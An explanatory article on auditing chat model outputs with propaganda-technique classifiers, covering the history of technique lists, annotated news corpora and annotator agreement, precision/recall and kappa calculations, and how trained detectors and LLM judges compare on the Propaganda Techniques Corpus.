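# Auditing language model outputs with propaganda technique classifiers

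## What are propaganda techniques, and what is an audit for them?

Propaganda techniques are named ways of influencing readers through emotion or faulty reasoning, such as loaded language, the appeal to fear and the false dilemma. Teachers have used lists of them since the 1930s. In 2019 computer scientists began to mark them phrase by phrase in news articles and used the marked articles to train classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to text. The same classifiers can also label text written by a language model. Here, an audit is a systematic count of propaganda techniques in a defined sample of model outputs.

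### A marked example

In this invented example, a resident asks a chat model for a few lines on a parking charge and receives the draft below. Bold type marks each span, the exact stretch of text that contains a device.

> The council votes on Tuesday on a £2 daily parking charge for Mill Street. Officers expect it to raise about £90,000 a year for bus services. This **callous** plan would **strangle** the small shops along the road. **If it passes, parents will soon be hurrying their children past boarded-up windows and drug dealers.** **Either the council drops the charge or the town centre dies.**

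"Callous" and "strangle" are loaded language, which *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) defines as words or phrases with strong emotional implications, used to influence an audience. A plainer writer would say that the shops might lose customers because of the charge. The marks cover single words because the European Commission's annotation guidelines, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), extend a span of loaded language only while each extra word adds emotion, and "plan" adds none.

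The fourth sentence is an appeal to fear because it seeks support for an idea (rejecting the charge) by instilling anxiety or panic about the alternative. The word "fear" is not enough for the label. The 2023 guidelines also require the text to state or imply the conclusion that the fear supports, so "some traders fear losing customers" stays unmarked. The fourth sentence also leaps from a £2 charge to street crime, so an annotator could reasonably add a second label for slippery slope.

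The last sentence is a false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones when more exist. The council could also exempt the first hour or charge less. The label for this technique in the news corpora is "black-and-white fallacy". Piskorski and colleagues give a similar example: "Either we raise new taxes, or the roads will become unusable." The same words could also carry the fear label, since a dying town centre is a frightening prospect and spans may overlap.

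None of these marks depends on whether the charge would hurt trade. The guidelines warn annotators not to confuse the task with fact-checking, because a true claim can still use a propaganda technique. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) makes the same distinction between collections of text. The technique lists describe rhetoric in news, which need not be false, whereas misinformation often also involves degraded or faked evidence.

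### From seven devices to twenty-five

The list's best-known ancestor had seven entries. It appeared in November 1937 in the bulletin of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American non-profit body that taught the public to recognise propaganda. The article was unsigned, but Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, credits it to Clyde R. Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College. Lee and Lee (1939), in *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, then applied the seven devices to the radio speeches of Father Charles Coughlin and gave each a short definition:

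- Name calling gives an idea a bad label.
- A glittering generality ties something to a "virtue word" such as democracy.
- Transfer borrows the prestige of something revered, such as a flag or a church.
- Testimonial has a respected or hated person pronounce on the idea.
- Plain folks presents the speaker as one of the people.
- Card stacking selects facts or falsehoods to make the best or worst possible case.
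- Band wagon tells the audience that everybody is doing it.

The collected bulletins of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) have no separate entries for fear and the false dilemma. Both come under name calling, as in the charge against Al Smith, a Catholic candidate for president, that "We must choose between Washington and Rome." The same volume suggests that two or three members of a discussion group sit apart and report which devices the others use, which is an audit by hand. But Sproule writes that because the categories overlapped, they did not suit the quantitative content analysis that the political scientist Harold Lasswell was developing.

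Eighty years later, Da San Martino and colleagues needed categories that annotators could count. Earlier lists ranged from Miller's seven techniques to at least 24 in a handbook of argument by Anthony Weston and 69 on Wikipedia. The researchers kept eighteen that occur in journalism and that a reader can judge from the text alone. They left out card stacking because spotting it requires comparing the article with outside sources. As a result, an audit using these categories can give a count of zero to a model draft that misleads purely by omission.

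| Device (2019 list) | Short definition |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words or phrases with strong emotional implications, used to influence an audience |
| Name calling or labelling | Giving the target a label that the audience hates, fears or admires |
| Repetition | Repeating a message until the audience accepts it |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger, better, worse or smaller than it is |
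| Doubt | Questioning the credibility of someone or something |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Seeking support for an idea by instilling anxiety or panic about the alternative |
| Flag-waving | Playing on national or group feeling to promote an idea |
| Causal oversimplification | Assuming one cause where there are several |
| Slogans | A brief and striking phrase, often with emotional appeal |
| Appeal to authority | Treating a claim as true only because an authority supports it |
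| Black-and-white fallacy | Presenting two options as the only ones when more exist; in the extreme case, allowing only one |
| Thought-terminating cliché | A stock phrase that discourages further thought |
| Whataboutism | Charging an opponent with hypocrisy without answering the argument |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Discrediting an idea because a hated group likes it |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material that draws attention from the issue |
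| Bandwagon | Urging a course because everyone else is taking it |
| Obfuscation | Deliberately unclear words that leave the meaning to the audience |
| Straw man | Refuting a distorted version of the opponent's claim |

The list has kept changing. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) cut it to fourteen techniques for a competition between detection systems, merging rare techniques and dropping obfuscation. The Commission's 2023 guidelines list 23, including the appeal to values and the appeal to time ("act now"). In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) applied a 25-technique version, which adds false equivalence and the appeal to pity, to parliamentary debates and Telegram posts. Recent work tends to use the term "persuasion techniques" for much the same thing. Audits that use different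 lists will give different totals for the same text, so a total means little unless the audit names its list.

A text can use a propaganda technique without being propaganda. In *Propaganda & Persuasion*, Jowett and O'Donnell (2015) define propaganda as "the deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions ..." to get a response that serves the propagandist's intent. By "deliberate" they mean willful, intentional and premeditated, and in an earlier edition they add that finding the purpose takes considerable investigation. The French thinker Jacques Ellul, whom they discuss, did not require intent and regarded nearly all biased messages as propagandistic, even when the bias was unconscious. Da San Martino and colleagues avoided the dispute in 2020 by having annotators label techniques, because propaganda is too broad a concept for marking fragments. Counting techniques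 in a model's output therefore does not measure how much of it is propaganda, whatever one decides about a model's intent.

### The steps of an audit

A city might want to know how often a chat model uses propaganda techniques when residents ask about local policy. The auditor starts with the prompts, because they determine what the result covers. A request for a campaign leaflet invites loaded language more than a request for a neutral summary does, so the rate for one is a poor guide to the rate for the other. The auditor might make both requests for each of 200 local policies. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, one draft per prompt is a small sample. Five drafts per prompt would give 2,000 texts. The auditor should also record the model version and its settings so that others can repeat the count.

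An audit also needs a unit of analysis, which can be a span, sentence, paragraph, article or chat turn (a single message in a conversation). The choice can greatly change the reported rate. The Mill Street draft contains four spans, and three of its five sentences contain a device, so its rate is 60% by sentence but 100% by whole text. Whole-text rates also rise with length. If every sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing a device, 23% of five-sentence drafts and 87% of forty-sentence drafts would contain at least one, with no change in how the model writes.

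Human writing provides no single baseline rate of propaganda techniques. The Propaganda Techniques Corpus (PTC), the annotated news collection that came with the 2019 list, has 7,485 marked spans in 21,230 sentences, or about 35 per hundred sentences. Because some sentences contain several spans, the share of sentences with any technique is lower, about 24% in the test set. In the Slavic corpus, Piskorski and colleagues found techniques in 46% of Polish sentences, 50% of Bulgarian and 59% of Russian ones. Those texts come from heated debates, and the annotators used a longer list of techniques, so the higher rates do not show that the writers are more manipulative than journalists.

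Next the auditor runs either a trained detector or an LLM judge. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to annotated examples, usually built on a smaller language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. It learns to recognize techniques from the spans that annotators marked, so it also picks up the annotators' habits and oversights. An LLM judge is a general language model that labels the text using definitions, and sometimes examples, given in a prompt. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) compared both kinds on the PTC. It also tested a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on annotated examples, which makes it a trained detector. An auditor can change an LLM judge's definitions by editing the prompt, while a trained detector needs new labels.

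Both kinds of detector make mistakes, so people must label a random sample of the same outputs by hand, ideally without seeing the detector's answers. The sample must include text that the detector did not flag, because checking only flagged text reveals false alarms but not missed techniques. The auditor reports results only after this check, giving the rate of each technique per unit of text, the size of the hand-labeled sample, and the errors found in it.

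### Measuring the detector

The human labels in that sample serve as reference labels. In an example with invented numbers, two annotators agree on reference labels for 1,000 sentences of model output, and the auditor compares those labels with the detector's flags for loaded language.

| | Device present (humans) | Device absent (humans) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 70 | 60 | 130 |
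| Detector does not | 30 | 840 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of sentences that contain the device, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The detector flags 130 sentences, so its raw count would put prevalence at 13%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 70 of 130, or 54%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of device-free sentences that the detector flags, here 60 of 900, or 6.7%. Readers often confuse it with precision, which has a different denominator.

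F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.61

Accuracy, the share of all sentences that the detector classifies correctly, would be much higher at 91%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%.

Precision depends on how common a technique is as well as on the detector. Suppose recall is still 70% and the false-positive rate is still 6.7%, but the model being audited uses loaded language in only 2% of sentences. Among 1,000 sentences, the detector finds 14 of the 20 real cases and raises about 65 false alarms. Precision falls to 18%, and the detector flags 8% of sentences, four times the true rate. Precision measured on partisan news therefore does not apply to text where loaded language is rarer.

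The PTC shows an extreme case of the same dependence. Da San Martino and colleagues scored a baseline that flags every sentence. Its recall is 100%, its precision equals the test set's prevalence of 23.9%, and its F1 is 0.39. Any sentence-level F1 on that test set should be compared with 0.39, not zero.

Most detectors produce a confidence score and flag text when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has to choose. The tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) lets users set the threshold with a slider. A higher threshold generally raises precision and lowers recall, and it changes the number of flags. The same tool covers 23 propaganda techniques, and its F1 can be averaged across them in two ways. Its macro F1, which weights every technique equally, is 0.24, while its micro F1, which pools all the decisions and so gives common techniques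 more weight, is 0.42. A macro F1 below the micro F1 usually means that the detector does worse on rare techniques.

A detector can mark a span that only partly matches the reference, so Da San Martino and colleagues give partial credit for the characters that overlap. If a detector marks "callous plan" (12 characters) where the reference has "callous" (7), the match earns 7/12 towards precision and full credit towards recall. It earns nothing if the detector names the wrong technique.

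Agreement coefficients compare labellers with each other, after allowing for the matches that chance alone would produce. The simplest is Cohen's kappa, for two labellers who judge the same units:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the rows of the table came from a second person instead of a detector, the two labellers would agree on 910 of 1,000 sentences, or 0.91. One labels 13% of sentences "present" and the other 10%, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.13 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.90, or about 0.80. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, would then be 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two labellers and to missing labels. Gamma, the coefficient used for the PTC, handles spans, where labellers must decide where a device begins and ends as well as what to call it.

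## How were the annotated news corpora made, and do annotators agree?

Two professional annotators who mark the same news article separately often mark different spans. On the PTC, their agreement, measured by gamma, was only about 0.3, so Da San Martino and colleagues had each pair meet to settle its differences. Detectors learn from the settled labels. Researchers later used similar procedures to build corpora for other languages and periods, and some annotators now start from a language model's suggestions.

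### Building the PTC

The PTC's first release has 451 articles. Da San Martino and colleagues chose the outlets with the help of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where journalists profile news outlets. The site classed 13 of the outlets as propagandistic and 36 as not. The 13 supplied 372 articles (82.5%), and three of them, Freedom Outpost, Frontpage Magazine and shtfplan.com, supplied 244, more than half the corpus. The site's ratings affected which articles went into the corpus, but annotators could mark propaganda techniques in articles from any outlet.

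The researchers decided against crowdsourcing, partly because learning eighteen techniques takes too long for casual online workers. In early trials, they found that the average annotator could not set personal beliefs aside and was unlikely to recognise propaganda that matched those beliefs. They hired six professionals from the company A Data Pro, four to annotate and two to consolidate their work. The annotators had definitions, examples and a flowchart of questions to narrow down the techniques.

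In a trial on six articles, the four annotators reached a gamma agreement of 0.34 on span locations and 0.31 when the technique also had to match. The researchers then split the work into two stages. Two annotators first marked each article independently, then met with a consolidator to discuss every span and agree on a final version. The annotation took 395 hours of work in total, or about 53 minutes per article.

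### How far the annotators agreed

The first two rows of the table compare annotators who worked alone. The other rows compare each annotator with the final labels.

| Comparison | Gamma, spans only | Gamma, spans and techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Annotators 3 and 4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Annotator 1 and final labels | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 2 and final labels | 0.74 | 0.72 |
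| Annotator 3 and final labels | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 4 and final labels | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Gamma is a pessimistic measure, but Da San Martino and colleagues still considered the first-stage values low. The values fall by only 0.06 when the technique must also match, so annotators who marked the same words mostly chose the same technique. They disagreed mainly because one annotator had missed a span. If one person labels a sample of model drafts for an audit, a second person would therefore probably mark a noticeably different set of spans.

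Agreement values measured against the final labels overstate how well people agree independently, because each annotator helped decide those labels. These values also vary widely. The consolidators' meetings kept 70% of the spans that only annotator 1 had marked, but 31% of those that only annotator 4 had marked.

Researchers often treat human agreement as a ceiling for detectors. Gamma and F1 are different scales, so a gamma of 0.3 does not limit a detector to an F1 of 0.3. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how a lone annotator would score. In the first stage, one annotator but not the other marked 11,122 spans, and the meetings kept 5,921 of them. Both annotators can therefore have found at most 1,564 of the corpus's 7,485 final spans. Added together, the annotators' correct marks come to at most 5,921 + 2 × 1,564 = 9,049:

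- Recall is at most 9,049 / (2 × 7,485), or 60%.
- Precision is at most 9,049 / (11,122 + 2 × 1,564), or 64%.
- F1 is therefore at most about 0.62.

This estimate covers only finding the spans and ignores disagreements over where a span begins and ends. A detector could in principle exceed the estimate, because it learns from labels that two annotators and a consolidator have corrected. But any mistakes left in the labels after the meetings still limit its measured score. For example, if everyone missed a loaded word, a detector that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm.

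Agreement is also weak evidence that the labels are right, since two annotators can share a misunderstanding. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) studied a project in which an expert continuously oversaw people labelling 22 techniques in memes, and found that agreement alone was an inadequate test of correctness.

When researchers measure agreement also matters. For INDI-PROPspan, a corpus of 3,922 spans and 20 techniques, nine annotators labelled articles in rounds, compared their answers and refined the guidelines. They repeated this until agreement was satisfactory, according to *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026). A score from the last round measures agreement among annotators who have already discussed their differences, and a newcomer using the same guidelines might agree with them less.

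Some techniques are hard to annotate even for trained teams. Piskorski and colleagues had two native speakers with experience of annotating disinformation label each document in their Slavic corpus, and a curator corrected their work. Whataboutism and red herrings were still particularly hard to identify in complex debates, where a change of topic can seem relevant. Obfuscation was difficult because annotators have to notice a lack of clarity, which no single word shows.

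### A few techniques supply most of the labels

For the SemEval-2020 competition, Da San Martino and colleagues enlarged the PTC to 536 articles from mid-2017 to early 2019, with 8,981 marked snippets. At least three experts not involved in the original labelling rechecked the 90 new test articles, so the test labels had one more review than the training labels. Agreement between individual annotators and the final labels, measured by gamma, averaged about 0.6.

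One of the competition's fourteen classes combined whataboutism, straw man and red herring, and another combined bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum. Loaded language was still the most common, about twice as frequent as name calling. *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a report by one of the competing teams, gives the shares for 1,043 of the snippets. The table compares some of these shares with the counts from the 2019 corpus.

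| Device | Spans in 2019 PTC | Share of 2019 spans | Share of 2020 sample | Mean length in 2019, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,547 | 34.0% | 30.7% | 24 |
| Name calling or labelling | 1,294 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 26 |
| Repetition | 767 | 10.2% | 12.6% | 17 |
| Doubt | 562 | 7.5% | under 10% | 123 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 367 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 94 |
| Appeal to authority | 169 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 131 |
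| Black-and-white fallacy | 134 | 1.8% | under 10% | 98 |

The 2019 corpus has 19 spans of loaded language for every span of black-and-white fallacy, and seven for every span of appeal to fear. It has only 15 straw man spans. Annotators marked both the original phrase and its repeats, which inflates the count for repetition.

Because of this imbalance, a detector has few examples of the rare techniques to learn from, and it can raise its overall score by favouring the common ones. *CyberWallE at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) describes a system that labelled 36% of appeals to fear as loaded language. An audit with such a system would overcount loaded language and undercount appeals to fear.

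Detectors are also hard to test on rare techniques. The 2019 test set had 101 articles, which would contain about 30 black-and-white fallacies if the fallacies were spread evenly through the corpus. If a detector found 15 of those 30, its recall would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Techniques cluster in particular articles. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019) describes an earlier competition that used 497 articles. Appeals to fear made up 4.0% of the labels in its 350 training articles but 12.2% in its 61 development articles. The same annotators labelled both sets with the same method, so the choice of articles alone may account for this threefold difference. The share of each technique could vary just as much between audits of a few dozen model drafts.

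### Labels for whole outlets and for paragraphs

Labelling outlets takes far less work than labelling spans. QProp, a large corpus that Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues released in 2019, gives each whole article the label of its outlet, either propagandistic or non-propagandistic. Da San Martino and colleagues write that this inevitably adds noise. Propagandistic outlets sometimes publish objective articles to increase their credibility, and outlets known for objectivity sometimes publish articles that promote an agenda.

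This noise has a pattern that a classifier can exploit. Suppose a fifth of a partisan site's articles are plain reports. A reader who judged every article correctly would disagree with a fifth of the site's labels. A classifier that only recognised the site's layout and favourite subjects would match every label and appear more accurate than the reader. For this reason, Da San Martino and colleagues accept inherited labels for training but not for a fair test. A classifier trained on inherited labels is also of little use for counting techniques, because even in the PTC, which comes mostly from propagandistic outlets, most sentences contain no technique.

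The corpus for SemEval-2023 Task 3, another competition, falls between these two approaches because its labels apply to whole paragraphs. It covers 23 techniques and nine languages. According to the guidelines from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, more than 30 people annotated about 1,000 documents in the first six languages. A paragraph can have several labels, but they do not show how many times each technique appears. The Mill Street draft, taken as one paragraph, has four spans but would get three labels, because its two loaded words share one label.

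The labels in this corpus are less concentrated than in the PTC. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) reports that loaded language makes up 22% of the training labels, name calling 16%, doubt 13%, appeal to fear 5% and false dilemma 2%. Using a longer list of techniques and labelling whole paragraphs both tend to reduce the share of a technique that writers use several times in a row. The labels were still uneven, and the study, which measured techniques in four collections of disinformation-related text, left out seven of the 23 techniques because each made up less than 2% of the training labels.

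### Newer corpora and help from language models

*PropaInsight* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of information that the earlier labels lack. It describes the feeling or thought that each use of a technique evokes in readers, which it calls the appeal, and the underlying intent of each article's author. Annotators added both to 79 PTC articles, but each task had only one annotator, so the researchers could not measure agreement. Annotators could keep suggestions from GPT-4, and did so for 75% of the appeals and 60% of the intents. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions were good, but a plausible suggestion may also have discouraged annotators from writing their own.

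The same project includes about 1,100 synthetic articles, which GPT-4 wrote from neutral summaries of real news with instructions to insert three chosen techniques. They average about 3.5 labelled techniques each, compared with 12.8 in the 79 human-written articles, mostly because the human-written articles are longer. Per hundred words, the human-written articles have 1.4 labelled techniques and the two synthetic sets have 1.3 and 1.0. The synthetic figures may be too low because nobody checked whether GPT-4 had also used techniques in other sentences. If a detector correctly flagged one of those unlabelled techniques, it would be counted as a false alarm.

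Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, tested whether a model's suggestions help annotators agree. In the first round, three annotators read 355 tweets that an earlier project had identified as Russian propaganda, and chose the most significant of the fourteen techniques for each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, and all three agreed on only 8% of the tweets. In the second round, the annotators saw spans and technique labels from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, but not the model's choice for the whole tweet. Alpha rose to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds.

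Some of the improvement may not come from better judgement. The researchers replaced only one annotator between rounds, so the others had already practised. They also chose new tweets for the second round, using the model's labels to balance the sample. People who see the same hints also tend to agree more, even if the hints are wrong. The annotators' majority choice matched the model's hidden choice with a kappa of 0.84. Reference labels made this way would favour the same model if an auditor later tested it as an LLM judge.

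The choice of categories also affects agreement. In *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) devised seventeen labels for what the writer of a tweet is trying to achieve, such as shifting blame. They report a kappa of 0.31 for these labels, compared with 0.59 for the technique labels of Sahitaj and colleagues, and conclude that more realistic categories are harder to apply consistently. Annotators often disagreed because the writer could plausibly have several aims in the same tweet.

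The size of that gap is uncertain because the 0.59 matches, to three decimal places, the alpha from the round in which annotators saw a model's suggestions. The comparison may therefore reflect those suggestions as well as the categories. Lower agreement did not hurt the best model's performance. When models sorted tweets into each scheme's broad groups, the top weighted F1 was 0.69 with the new scheme and 0.66 with the older one.

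*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) provides technique labels, spans and written explanations for about 27,000 English and 21,000 Arabic texts. At least two people annotated each English article, and an expert resolved their disagreements. The annotators' agreement with the final labels, measured by gamma, was 0.54 for English and 0.55 for Arabic. This is within the range for the PTC's annotators, so the categories are still not easy to apply after seven years of use.

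An OpenAI model wrote the explanations in ProBel after receiving the final labels and spans. The explanations can show a reader why a label might apply, but they are not independent evidence that it does. ProBel also has the usual imbalance between techniques, with the three most common covering 67% of the English texts that contain any technique and 95% of the Arabic ones.

### How news differs from model output

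An auditor who uses these corpora to study a chat model applies labels from news articles to a different kind of writing. The PTC's articles end in early 2019, and several of its published examples concern Donald Trump and the Mueller investigation. The articles in the 2023 corpus date from 2020 to 2022, according to University of Massachusetts lecture slides. ProBel's English articles cover late 2023 and early 2024, with much about the Israeli–Palestinian war. A detector trained on the insults and slogans of one period may miss later ones. It may also associate a subject with propaganda because partisan sites wrote about it most.

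News articles contain a lot of quoted speech, and the PTC's annotators marked propaganda techniques inside quotations. One of the corpus's examples of a slogan is "BUILD THE WALL!", from a sentence that only reports that Trump tweeted it. The label therefore applies to the words, whether or not the journalist endorses them. Detectors have trouble with such passages. *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) lists a quotation mark before a span, and "according to" after it, among the features associated with wrong classifications. When a model summarises a politician's speech, a detector can flag the summary for the politician's language.

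Chat answers also address the reader as "you", give instructions, list options and end with caveats, which news articles seldom do. The annotated corpora have few examples of these features, marked or unmarked, so a detector can learn little from them about which are harmless. For instance, the PTC's black-and-white class includes text that allows only one option. "Call an ambulance now" comes close to that, though it is good advice in an emergency.

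Few model outputs have human labels. For *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), a study of everyday conversations with models, two experts labelled 53 model responses using a different list of persuasive techniques. After they discussed their disagreements, kappa was 0.85 with all decisions pooled but 0.60 when averaged across techniques, which suggests that they agreed less on the rarer ones. On 65 Reddit comments written by people, both figures were 0.91.

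## How do the detectors work, and how accurate are they on news?

Published F1 scores for detecting propaganda techniques in the PTC range from about 0.2 to about 0.6, mainly because researchers test detectors on different tasks. For example, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) report in *Unmasking Propaganda* an F1 of 0.636 for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. They present it as a new record on the SemEval-2020 task of naming techniques, where the winning score was 0.62. The two scores cannot show which system is better, because the 2020 systems only had to name the technique in a phrase that annotators had already marked, whereas Gemini had to list every technique in a whole article.

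### Five tasks with similar names

A hypothetical detector that can assign only one label, loaded language, shows how much F1 depends on the task. In the Mill Street draft, it correctly marks "callous" and "strangle", but it also marks the sentence about drug dealers, which is an appeal to fear, and misses the closing false dilemma. Given the four spans to classify, it labels them all loaded language. The table gives its F1 on each task, next to a leading published score.

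| Task | What the detector must return | Invented detector, Mill Street draft | Published F1, PTC articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label sentences | Whether each sentence contains any device | 0.80 | 0.61 (2019) |
| Find spans | The exact stretches, without names | 0.86 | 0.52 (2020) |
| Name given spans | The device in each stretch that people have marked | 0.50 | 0.62 (2020) |
| Find and name spans | The stretches and their devices | 0.57 | 0.23 (2019) |
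| Label the article | A list of the devices that occur anywhere in it | 0.50 | 0.64 (2026) |

The published scores for 2019 come from Da San Martino and colleagues, those for 2020 from the SemEval-2020 report, and the last from Creanga and colleagues.

Each task also has its own trivial baseline. When the spans are given, a program that always answered "loaded language" would score about 0.34 on the 2019 corpus, because that is the technique's share of the marked spans. Labelling whole articles is also lenient, because one correct hit anywhere in an article is enough and the average article has 875 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gemini's F1 was 0.94 for loaded language, which most of the articles contain, and 0.18 for bandwagon. The paper calls Gemini's overall 0.636 a macro score, but it appears to pool all the decisions, since the fourteen separate F1 scores average only 0.52.

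An earlier comparison probably mixed tasks in the same way. In *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection*, Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina (2023) had GPT-4 label whole articles and called its F1 of 0.58 comparable to the 0.63 other researchers had reported for RoBERTa. But that RoBERTa model processed at most 120 tokens at a time, so it is very unlikely to have labelled whole articles.

For an audit, the most useful scores are those for labelling sentences and for finding and naming spans. The spans in a new model draft have not been marked, so a detector that can only name the technique in a given span is not enough. A label for a whole article is too coarse, because it cannot show whether the draft contains one loaded word or twenty.

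### The 2019 network: a sentence gate on token labels

Da San Martino and colleagues published a detector along with the PTC. They called it a multi-granularity network because it works on sentences and on tokens. It processes a sentence in five steps:

1. BERT converts each token, and the sentence as a whole, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context.
2. A sentence layer uses the whole-sentence numbers to score how likely the sentence is to contain any device.
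3. A gate turns that score into a single weight, w.
4. A token layer gives each token nineteen scores, one for each of the eighteen devices and one for "no device".
5. The network multiplies all nineteen scores by w and uses the results to label the token.

If w is zero, the network predicts no device anywhere in the sentence. A plain sentence such as "Officers expect it to raise about £90,000 a year for bus services" should get a weight near zero, which helps prevent false alarms on single words.

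The researchers tried two kinds of gate. A ReLU gate sets negative scores to zero, so it can rule a sentence out completely. A sigmoid gate produces a weight between 0 and 1 and only lowers the token scores. The sigmoid gate did better on spans. Its F1 for finding spans and naming their techniques was 0.226, compared with 0.214 for BERT without a gate. Precision rose from 0.21 to 0.24, while recall stayed at 0.21.

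Multiplying nineteen scores by the same positive number does not change which one is highest. The sigmoid gate therefore probably helps mainly during training, when low-weight sentences have less influence on the token layer. The ReLU gate did better at labelling sentences, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.58 for plain BERT.

### RoBERTa-CRF and the 0.62 from 2020

In the 2019 competition, the best system for finding and naming propaganda techniques reached an F1 of only 0.25. The SemEval-2020 organisers split finding and naming into separate tasks, which is one reason the published scores look higher. A team from Hitachi won the span-finding task with 0.52, and ApplicaAI came second with 0.49. ApplicaAI won the naming task with 0.62. The organisers later found a bug in their scoring software, but they report that the corrected ranking is much the same.

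ApplicaAI's span finder combines RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a conditional random field (CRF). RoBERTa scores each token as inside or outside a span. If a program simply took the better score for each token, it could cut a phrase into pieces. In "boarded-up windows and drug dealers", it might leave out the dull word "and". A CRF also scores each pair of neighbouring labels, and it chooses the sequence of labels with the highest total:

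total = sum of the token scores + sum of the scores for neighbouring labels

Suppose the token score for "and" is 0.5 points higher for "outside" than for "inside", but leaving the span and re-entering it lowers the total score by 2 points more than staying inside. The CRF then keeps "and" in the span.

The team also enlarged its training data by self-training. It ran the trained span finder on 500,000 unlabelled sentences, then retrained the model on both the human and the machine-made labels. To get more training examples for the naming task, the team used the span finder to pick new phrases out of ordinary text and a preliminary classifier to name the technique in each. The final classifier took each phrase and the text around it as input. It combined several models, some trained only on the human labels and one also on the machine-made labels.

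So the CRF is part of the span finder, and the 0.62 is the score on the naming task. Later papers often conflate the two. *When Agents Persuade* (2026), which builds sentence-level detectors for use on model output, cites 0.62 as the top score of a RoBERTa model with a CRF on "fine-grained propaganda detection". A reader could easily conclude that one system both found and named devices that well. If ApplicaAI's classifier had been as accurate on the spans its own finder marked as it was in the naming task, the combined F1 would have been roughly 0.49 × 0.62, or 0.30.

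ApplicaAI's overall F1 was 0.62, but its scores varied widely by technique: 0.77 for loaded language, 0.74 for name calling, 0.45 for appeal to fear, and 0.23 for causal oversimplification.

Both systems are old, but later scores on the same corpus are not much higher. For naming the technique in a given span, the organisers raised the score to 0.636 by combining the predictions of the three best 2020 systems by vote. For finding and naming together, *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* reports an average F1 of 0.235 for a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. Two of the leading 2020 systems scored 0.09 and 0.17 in the same test. This test measures overlap differently from the 2019 test, so the difference between 0.235 and the earlier 0.226 does not establish progress.

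The same paper includes a rare comparison between a detector and people. On its Indian news corpus, annotators' spans scored 0.63 against each other's, while the fine-tuned Mistral averaged 0.41 across techniques. The human score comes from only 46 spans, and the researchers deliberately included borderline cases, so typical agreement may be higher.

### GPT-4's 0.16 against RoBERTa-CRF's 0.67

Jose and Greenstadt tested whether general language models could replace trained detectors. They gave PTC articles to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and, for each of six techniques, asked for every phrase that used it. They tried five ways of prompting, including a worked example, step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over several answers. Where they tried several wordings, they reported the one with the highest score. GPT-4 was the best of the three language models, with a macro F1 of 0.16,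 compared with 0.67 for RoBERTa-CRF. They concluded that the language models perform inadequately.

The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 had to search whole articles for propaganda phrases, while the 0.67 comes from a task in which annotators had already found them. The six RoBERTa-CRF scores behind the 0.67 include 0.80 for loaded language, 0.74 for name calling and 0.48 for appeal to fear. All six match, to two decimal places, the scores in the SemEval-2020 report for ApplicaAI's classifier on the task of naming the technique in a given phrase.

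Those scores also come from the competition's development set, on which teams could submit unlimited attempts and see each result. On the final test set, ApplicaAI's overall score fell from 0.70 to 0.62, and its score for exaggeration or minimisation fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

Jose and Greenstadt's other baseline, the 2019 multi-granularity network, is fairer because it also had to find its own phrases. It had a macro F1 of 0.14 on the same six techniques. GPT-4's small lead comes entirely from name calling, where it scored 0.32 and the network scored zero. On the other five techniques, the network averaged 0.17 and GPT-4 averaged 0.14. In this study, a general model from early 2024 therefore performed about as poorly as a five-year-old trained detector.

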